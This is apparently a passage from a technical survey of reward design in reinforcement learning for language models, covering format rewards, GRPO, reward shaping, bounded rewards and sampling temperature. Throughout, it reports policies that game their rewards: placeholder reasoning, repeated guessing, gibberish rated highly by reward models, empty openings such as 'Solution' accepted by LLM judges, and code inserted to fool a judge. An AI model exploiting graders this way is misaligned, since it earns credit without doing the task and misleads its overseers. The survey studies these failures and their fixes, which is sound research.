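| 1 correct, 3 well formed but wrong, 4 malformed | 1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Same group | 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 |

With the larger format reward, the update reinforces three wrong answers alongside the correct one, because their reward of 1 is above the group mean of 0.625. With the smaller format reward, those three answers receive 0.1, which is below the mean of 0.175, so the update makes them less likely.

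This effect stops once every rollout uses the tags, since the format reward then adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The format reward does little harm if the policy learns to use the tags quickly without changing how it reasons. But the policy may find an easy way to satisfy the rule that also makes correct answers less likely.

### Why hard problems favour form

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. Let a correct answer receive a reward of α, a well-formed but wrong answer β, and a malformed output γ, with α > β > γ, and assume that every correct answer is well formed. For a given problem, let C be the probability that the policy's answer is correct and F the probability that it is well formed.

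They show that the update moves the policy's reasoning towards a mixture of the reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β) × C, and the reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, right or wrong, with weight (β − γ) × F.

Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and 90% of answers are well formed. On an easy problem with C = 0.8, the weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for form, so form accounts for 53% of the total. This does little harm, because eight in nine well-formed answers are correct. On a hard problem with C = 0.01, the weights are 0.01 and 0.9, so form accounts for 99% of the total. Only one in 90 well-formed answers is correct, so the reward draws the policy almost entirely towards well-formed wrong answers.

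Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences α − β and β − γ matter, so making the reward for wrong answers negative would not remove the incentive to get the form right. Rewards of 0, −1 and −2 produce the same expected update as 2, 1 and 0. The incentive disappears only if β equals γ, which means giving no reward for form alone.

Their correction divides each part of the reward by how often the policy already earns it:

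reward = (α − β)/C if correct + (β − γ)/F if well formed.

The two weights then become α − β and β − γ, however difficult the problem is. The trainer estimates C and F from the rollouts. In the group above with one correct answer and three well-formed wrong ones, C is 1/8 and F is 1/2. The correct answer now earns 8 + 2 = 10 points, each well-formed wrong answer earns 2, and each malformed output earns 0. The mean is 2, so the advantage of the well-formed wrong answers falls from +0.54 to zero.

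The correction cannot help the group with no correct answer. The estimate of C is zero, no rollout receives the larger reward, and GRPO's division again gives +1.73 and −0.58. The correction therefore helps on a hard problem only when the policy solves it in at least one rollout.

### Meeting the rule without its purpose

A program can check for tags far more easily than it can check that the text between them is reasoning. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, ran into this difficulty when they trained a 7B Qwen model on puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. With their early format rules, they repeatedly saw the policy do the following:

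- skip the reasoning section and answer directly
- put the reasoning inside the answer tags
- guess repeatedly without proper reasoning
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- give a correct answer in a layout the program couldn't read
- go back to reasoning after it had already answered
- fill the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here"

That last phrase closely resembles the placeholder text in their own prompt. The unreadable correct answers are a different kind of failure, because the policy loses reward for them instead of gaining it.

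Xie and colleagues responded by tightening the rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning section had to contain real reasoning, and the program had to be able to extract the conclusion. They also ended each prompt with an opening think tag, which made the format much easier for a base model to follow. They describe the result as "nearly unhackable". The model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89% after training. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, it rose from 1% to 67%. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the stricter rules contributed.

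A learned reward model can fail to enforce even a simple format instruction. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks that included two sets of maths problems. The instructions for GSM8K, the grade-school set, required four hash signs before the answer, while those for the competition set required a box. With each of three learned reward models, the policy ended up using the box for both. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.0 to 0.00, although its score on the competition problems rose from 19.8 to between 35.8 and 72.6 across the three. A policy trained with task-specific rewards, including a program that checked the maths answers, scored 95.3 on GSM8K.

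Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking". A simpler explanation is that the three reward models gave little reward for keeping the two formats apart, so the policy settled on one. In either case, a zero on GSM8K is weak evidence that the policy can't do the arithmetic. The result also supports DeepSeek's preference for using programs to score tasks with checkable answers.

A program that scores outputs can be just as easy to satisfy if its rules are loose. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4B Qwen model to write recipes as JSON. Before weighting, their reward gives 0.5 points for a code block, 0.3 for the word "json", 1 for including all the required field names, 1 for valid JSON, and up to 1 for content that overlaps with the reference recipe. After weighting, the code block and the word "json" are worth 0.4 points together, and perfect content is worth 0.5. A valid recipe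 with every field name but no content would therefore earn about 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points.

The policy did not visibly exploit the bonus for those strings. Its content accuracy was 84.5% with the bonus and 84.2% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The bonus may have been harmless because the other parts of the reward still favoured real recipes, and because training lasted only 250 steps.

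### Rigid formats and weaker models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the R1-Zero approach to ten smaller base models and decided against a format reward. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared it with a strict version that gave −1 to any response that broke the format, for example by leaving the final answer outside a box.

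Under the strict version, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but its accuracy and reasoning length declined later in training. With the standard reward, average scores on six maths benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for the Llama model and from 40.3 to 55.2 for the Qwen model.

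Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty applies to many correct attempts. In the strict version, a correct answer outside the box earns −1 and a wrong answer inside it earns 0. If two of eight rollouts are correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed, the update reinforces the two boxed wrong answers and discourages the two correct ones. This explains the Llama result better than it explains the later decline of the Qwen model, which could already follow the format. The comparison covers only two models and one penalty size, and a milder penalty might have done less damage.

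A format reward can also discourage useful behaviour that risks formatting errors. *FrameThinker* (2025) answers questions about long videos by requesting particular frames over several turns. Its early experiments combined an accuracy reward with a format reward of similar size. The policy soon learned to answer at once, even with a random guess, because this reliably earned the format reward, while requesting a frame risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. The developers then dropped the format reward.

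Stricter rules don't always help, even when they target a real fault. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, describes a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the policy from continuing with gibberish. The rule could cause early collapse, and simple format rewards added to the accuracy reward often worked best. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had to keep tightening their rules. The results probably differ because they mainly added rules about the order of the tags, which a model can learn quickly, whereas a character limit penalizes a correct solution for one extra sentence.

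R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

### Why rewarding format alone can raise maths scores

In several experiments, maths scores rose even though the reward ignored correctness. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a policy rewarded only for format did about as well on both benchmarks over the first 15 steps as one rewarded for correctness. The paper attributes about 85% of this early improvement to learning the format. The format-only policy then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

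*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A format reward raised scores significantly, though less than the correctness reward did, and it worked about as well with one training problem as with 1,200. Test accuracy closely followed how many answers the model put in boxes.

This suggests that the base model was already producing correct answers that the scoring program couldn't find, and that the format reward taught it to put them in the right place. Better formatting can't fully explain the gains from the correctness reward, because accuracy on three of the benchmarks kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off at a high value. Those later gains may reflect better reasoning.

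*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from this change in where the answer appears. It compared four 7B models trained mainly on mathematics, three of them from SimpleRL-Zoo, with their base models on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. In one question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model gave the same answer in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks only the trained model's answer as right.

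The average gain from training was 22.5 points when measured with answer-reading programs copied from public code. It fell to 4.0 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also reads answers stated in the text, so 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently.

The three SimpleRL-Zoo models had come to box their answers more often without any format reward. A correctness reward can also teach format, because a model receives it only if the grading program can parse the answer.

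This explanation does not account for all of Lyu's results. On maths problems with free-form answers, both the base and the trained models already boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so almost none of the gain came from format. A 32B model trained with another recipe showed almost no format gain on the multiple-choice tests either. The possible gain from a format-only reward therefore depends on how often the base model, given the prompt in use, already puts its answers where the program checks for them.

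### Warm-up, gates and partial credit

One remedy is to teach the format before reinforcement learning begins, so that few malformed rollouts remain. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a 24B Mistral model by training it to imitate about 15,000 short worked solutions. After 100 or 500 steps of this training, the model began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but reached a lower peak accuracy. The peak was lower after 500 steps than after 100, and the model also checked its work less often.

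The loss may come from the short solutions rather than from learning the format early. DeepSeek started R1 on thousands of examples with a more natural, conversational style of reasoning, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer worked examples might avoid the problem. Xie and colleagues found nearly identical training curves for a base Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, which had slightly better test accuracy. Two other options take less work and avoid imitating worked examples. The prompt can supply the opening tag, as in *Logic-RL*, or training can begin with a format-only phase, which the results in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* suggest could be as short as 15 steps.

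Another remedy is to score correctness only after the output passes a format check. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 points for the right format and then 1 more for a correct answer. *Logic-RL* gives 1 point for passing the format check and −1 for failing it, then 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. Both designs deny malformed outputs credit for correctness, but they still reward correct formatting by itself. *LMM-R1* (2025), which trains models on images and text, makes the weight of the format reward adjustable.

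A stricter gate multiplies the two parts, so a well-formed response earns nothing unless its answer is also correct. The table applies the formula from Zhou and colleagues to a hard problem on which 1% of answers are correct and 90% are well formed. The calculation for *Logic-RL* assumes that malformed outputs contain no readable answer.

| Reward design | Correct | Well formed, wrong | Malformed | Share of weight on form |
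|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 1 point per part | 2 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Zeng and colleagues, strict version | 1 | 0 | −1 | 99% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | 98% |
| *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Format multiplied by correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Only multiplying the format reward by the accuracy reward removes the incentive to favour format over correctness. *What Broke & Why* likewise recommends making the reward depend on correctness once a policy starts to exploit a sum of several rewards. It describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

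However, multiplication makes rewards rarer early in training. If a policy answers correctly 5% of the time and, independently, uses the right format 10% of the time, only 0.5% of its rollouts receive a reward. About 96% of groups of eight would then contain no rewarded rollout and provide no learning signal, compared with 66% if format didn't affect the reward. Multiplication therefore works best after a warm-up, or with a format the model already follows.

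Graded partial credit makes rewards less scarce by rewarding each part of the structure separately. It suits tasks like the JSON recipes, where the structure is part of what the user needs. Hu and Wu found that removing the reward for valid JSON cut the share of valid outputs from 92.1% to 68.3%, and removing the reward for field names cut the share with the complete required structure from 89.7% to 45.6%. The policy learned valid syntax in the first 100 steps and improved the content afterwards. Hu and Wu call this an "emergent curriculum", but they had chosen weights that favoured structure to produce that sequence. A mask on the same base model made every output valid, but generation was about six times slower and content accuracy was lower, at 79.5%.

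Partial credit is harder to justify when the format only helps a program find an answer, because it gives the model another way to earn reward without solving the problem. A program that accepts more formats may be enough. Lyu's program found an answer in 87% of the base models' outputs, even though most of those answers were not in boxes. Such a program would still need a rule for outputs that state several answers, or it could reward the repeated guessing that Xie and colleagues saw.

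## Rewards that paid for text without meaning

A format reward is a form of reward shaping that can give a well-formed wrong answer too much reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards avoid this problem in every task. Its theorem also covers text and helps explain why bonuses for length or vocabulary are risky.

### Which bonuses are safe

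In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

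*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a bicycle on a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, so the direct route earns −3 + 100 = 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every forward move except the one into the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. A bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that heads straight for the goal.

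The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the change in potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let γ be 1. A forward step still earns an extra 3 points, but a backward step now loses 3. A round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

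Ng and colleagues proved that added rewards of this form never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Many such bonuses do no harm in practice, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the policy can collect only once may change which course of action is best. Parr (2024) writes in *Shaping* that a badly chosen potential can slow learning but leaves the best policy unchanged.

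For a language model, the starting state s₀ is the prompt, and s_T is the finished response after T tokens. When the added rewards are summed, with each one discounted, every potential between the first and the last cancels:

total added reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The finished response must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the total added reward depends on how the response ends, which could change the best policy, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If it is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt, so every response to that prompt receives the same addition. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the equivalent result for software that controls a language model over several steps.

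Suppose the potential is the number of legal citations written so far. With γ = 1, the policy earns 1 point each time it writes a citation, then loses all of those points when the response ends, so three citations add 3 − 3 = 0 points. A bonus added at the end is not subtracted. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each citation earns 0.5, a wrong answer with three citations earns 1.5 points, more than a correct answer with none.

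Potential-based shaping has no effect under the version of GRPO described earlier, because subtracting the group mean cancels any amount added equally to every rollout's reward. A bonus affects this kind of training only if it differs between rollouts, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover such bonuses. Potentials are more useful in methods that assign credit to individual tokens. For example, *Length Value Model* (2026) describes how a potential based on predicted length could guide token choices without making short responses worth more overall.

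### A legal model trained on style

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a reward made up entirely of surface features. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes/no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, using the formula

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

The formula measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. It does not include correctness. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and responses could be at most 256 tokens long. Training lasted 476 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt.

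They then tested the model on 320 new questions from the same 16 tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| No usable answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Before training, the model gave 288 usable answers, of which 160 were correct, for a conditional accuracy of 55.6%. Afterwards it gave 35, of which 23 were correct, or 65.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the original 55.6%, so the increase may be due to chance. In a smaller test on 84 questions, conditional accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five.

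The mix of questions also changed, with two of the 16 tasks supplying 18 of the 35 usable answers. If the model had kept its earlier conditional accuracy on each task, this mix would have produced 20 or 21 correct answers, so the gain beyond that is only two or three answers. The results therefore don't show that the model became better or worse at legal reasoning. Since 55.6% is not far above chance on yes/no questions, the model had little ability to lose.

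A ternary score with a wrong-answer penalty of 1 would largely hide the collapse, because it falls only from 10 to 3.4 points per hundred questions. Sahoo and Shenk recorded this score throughout training, and it stayed close to zero while the style reward climbed.

### Was it strategic abstention?

*Better Call Reward* calls the result "strategic abstention" in its subtitle. Sahoo and Shenk likewise wrote in an earlier abstract that the model had learned that long non-answers score higher than short correct answers. The later text is rightly more cautious.

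Their theoretical argument assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length whether or not it contains an answer. Under that assumption, a policy that never answers earns at least as much reward as any other policy with the same average features. But a long essay that ends with an answer earns just as much. The reward penalizes only brevity. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average rollout in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

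The 256-token limit is a simpler explanation. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and reached exactly 256 by the end. The reward for length keeps rising until about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The prompt puts the answer last, so a response cut off at the limit loses the answer.

In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a consumer contract. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without answering. That response contained no citations and none of the legal terms in the reward, so it scored higher only because of its length.

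Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached its length limit before it could answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, "missing answers" is a better description than "strategic abstention". The model was not declining questions it found difficult, and the reward gave no separate credit for declining, whereas methods such as TruthRL assign a value to "I don't know".

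Responses in other training runs similarly drifted towards the length limit. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average response length of models trained on legal and financial questions grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end of training, the cap cut off between 35% and 96% of responses.

The earlier abstract also stated that 89.3% of the citations after training were implausible. That average was misleading because the plausibility score gave zero to every response without a recognizable citation, so it mostly measured how many responses had none. On the 84-question test, all 12 case names that the program found passed its check, but the check is weak because it only requires each party's name to have at least three letters. One name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show which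 cases exist.

Sahoo and Shenk propose several changes to the reward, though they did not test them:

- Adding a reward for correctness. It would need a weight of more than about 2 to make a bare correct answer competitive with a long essay.
- Subtracting at least 0.5 points when there is no usable answer.
- Asking for the answer first and ending the length reward before the token limit.
- Counting only citations that appear in a case database.

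Putting the answer first is the easiest change and would prevent the limit from cutting it off. But it would not reward correct answers, so the correctness reward is still necessary. The experiment covers one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so the effect could be smaller or larger in other settings.

### Incoherent text with a high score

A policy can exploit a learned reward model in a similar way to a formula that counts citations, though the learned model is harder to inspect. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of new pairs.

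Gemma2-2B, a small open model, was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward to supply the baseline. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the responses got worse. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy produced phrases such as "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". Another policy, asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described Caribbean beaches and hotels at length without comparing prices.

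Sampling temperature doesn't explain this result, although high temperatures can also produce gibberish. Fu and colleagues kept the sampling settings the same when they changed the reward, and some of the other rewards prevented the collapse. The weakness isn't limited to small reward models, either. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model ranked first on a leading benchmark scored gibberish above reference answers written by GPT-5.

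### A reward with a ceiling

Fu and colleagues propose limiting how much the policy can gain from a very high score. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the starting model writes one or more reference responses to the prompt.
2. The reward model scores the policy's response and each reference.
3. The trainer subtracts each reference score from the policy's score.
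4. A sigmoid function converts each difference x into a number between 0 and 1, and the trainer averages the results.

The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the response's score minus the reference's score. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and leads of 2, 4 and 8 points get 0.88, 0.982 and 0.9997. The first 2 points of lead therefore add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. Under the statistical model commonly used to train reward models, the sigmoid's output is also the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference.

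PAR transforms the reward instead of adding to it, so it is not potential-based shaping. It keeps the order of responses to the same prompt, so if gibberish has the highest raw score, it still has the highest score after the transformation. But under PAR the gain in reward soon becomes too small to outweigh the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Evidence supports treating very high scores this way. The reward model's estimated preference probabilities roughly matched the verdicts of a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, but above that they became a poor guide to quality.

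Fu and colleagues also argue that a bounded reward is easier for the critic to predict. They prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². But with their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. A more direct argument is that the PAR reward is between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25.

The table gives results after one pass through the training data. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 judged both benchmarks.

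| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO training | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at any moment, probably because the limit rises with the policy's average score. Rescaling worked almost as well as PAR at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high. PAR worked well with only one reference response.

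To check the automatic judging, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run on another dataset. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. This supports the judge's overall win rate, but the researchers agreed on only 78% of pairs, and they were evaluating their own method.

PAR also prevented collapses under PPO with Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse with the raw score. PAR mainly keeps a good policy from deteriorating. Fu and colleagues found that it had only a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. They tested only conversation data, not reasoning tasks.

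PAR helped less under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the fact that GRPO has no critic for PAR to stabilize.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason, since it cancels PAR's compression much as it cancelled a smaller format reward. If half the rollouts in a group score 4 points above the reference and the other half score 8 above it, PAR shrinks the gap to less than 0.02, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. PAR's ceiling has little effect once every rollout in a group is near it.

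### Judges that accepted an opening phrase

Even a correct reference answer doesn't prevent this kind of failure if a language model checks the responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran RLVR with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and its yes or no became a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted them although no solution followed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), 94.26% of the outputs in the collapsed run were just "Thought Process:".

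*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally that the training objective depends only on the probability that the judge accepts a response, so it does not separate correct responses from wrongly accepted ones. Suppose a GRPO group contains two empty openings that the judge accepts and six real attempts, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.625, so the empty openings get an advantage of +0.77, the same as the correct solutions. Once every rollout is an accepted opening, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not move the policy back toward real attempts.

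Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table shows how often judges available in 2025 accepted them.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
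| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 judged responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same, plus 20,000 rejected openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows their fix. They generated solutions to 20,000 training questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it incorrect. A typical example is a statement that the problem requires finding an average. Training the judge on these sentences also protected it against phrases that were not among them. Its agreement with human graders stayed about the same, so it had not simply become stricter with every response.

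But most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary judged responses, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra openings mattered more for the worst case, reducing it from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Some other apparent remedies were unreliable. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before judging and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised its average rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where the judge may need the question to assess the response, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

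A fixed list of phrases is also an easier test than a policy that keeps searching for new weaknesses during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), policies learned to fool a specially trained verifier with single characters, such as an opening brace, or long meaningless text. An untrained version of the verifier and a rule-based program remained stable. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs and within about 170 steps. A simple program could reject empty outputs before they reach the judge.

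Longer outputs need other checks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy had to cite the features that explained a decision. It cited eight features when three were enough after being trained against an overly generous verifier, much as the legal model gained reward by writing more. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which made the judge accept wrong results. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

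A stronger judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. The policy trained with the stronger of two judges kept improving until the end of training, while the one trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200. Yet when the stronger judge credited a response with meeting a new criterion, a panel of other models unanimously disagreed in 15% to 21% of medical cases and 19% to 28% of scientific ones.

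## Temperature, truncation and clipping: how sampling settings limit what is learned

A reward acts only on text that appears in a rollout, so sampling settings limit what a policy can learn even when no rule forbids any output.

### How often a rare output appears

If an output has a probability of 0.01, the chance that it appears at least once in G rollouts is 1 − 0.99^G. That is 7.7% for 8 rollouts and 47% for 64. Reaching 95% takes 299 rollouts.

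A sampling temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the policy samples from its unmodified probabilities.

The table applies this to two rare outputs, with every choice being between two tokens. The first is "I don't know", which the policy begins with probability 0.01 and then always completes; otherwise it begins an answer. The second is a correct solution that starts with an unusual step, also with probability 0.01, followed by 200 routine tokens. Each routine token has probability 0.999, and a single wrong one makes the solution incorrect.

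| Temperature | Probability of "I don't know" | Seen in 8 rollouts | Seen in 64 rollouts | Probability of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 15.8% | 74.7% | 1.1% |
| 1.4 | 3.6% | 25.5% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| 1.6 | 5.4% | 35.6% | 97.0% | 0.4% |

A temperature of 0.6 nearly eliminates both outputs. As the temperature rises, the short reply keeps becoming more common, but the long solution does so only up to a point, because an error also becomes more likely at each of its 200 routine tokens.

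When a rare output is sampled and scores well, the update is strong. If one rollout in eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones gets the same advantage. But a rare correct solution is usually specific to its problem, while "I don't know" is the same phrase for every question, so reinforcing it once may make it more common elsewhere, sometimes to the point of constant abstention.

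Increasing the output's starting probability can help more than changing the temperature. If a prompt that permits abstention raised the probability of "I don't know" from 0.01 to 0.2, the phrase would appear in 83% of groups of eight responses at T = 1.

*POLARIS*, a recipe by An, Xie and colleagues for training small reasoning models, saves rare correct responses for later use. When all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the trainer replaces one with a correct response from an earlier pass through the data, if there is one. At a success rate of 1%, ten passes of eight rollouts have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct response. However, an older version of the policy wrote that response, so it may no longer be typical of what the current policy would write.

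### Training at low and high temperatures

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared three training temperatures on a 7B model during one stage of mathematics training. It also tracked entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For a single token, entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a choice at 99% to 1% has 0.056, and a certain choice has zero. The entropies below are averages over tokens, after adjusting for temperature. AIME is the mathematics competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

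| Training temperature | Entropy, start to end | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.15, then below 0.2 throughout | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

A temperature of 0.85 gave the best results, though on AIME 2025 it was only 0.1 points ahead of 1.0. The paper attributes the weaker results at 0.6 to too little exploration. At 1.0, early rewards were 3% to 4% lower than at 0.85, and the paper conjectures that this pushed the policy back towards its safest choices. As a rule of thumb, it recommends a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3.

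All the scores come from tests at a temperature of 0.6, so the best temperature for training need not be the best one for use. The 2.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is larger than the measurement error, since the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for such a score. But each temperature has only one result, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the lead.

Two other studies found that low temperatures gave worse results. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5B model on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. At a temperature of 0.6, both the reward and the AIME score fell early in training. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also gave better results late in training, when the already strong model might have seemed to need less exploration.

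*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training an 8B model to write code. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse results, while high ones could cause an "entropy explosion", in which the policy's choices become increasingly random. NVIDIA's finding that low temperature was unstable referred to the reward and test scores, not entropy, so the two findings are compatible.

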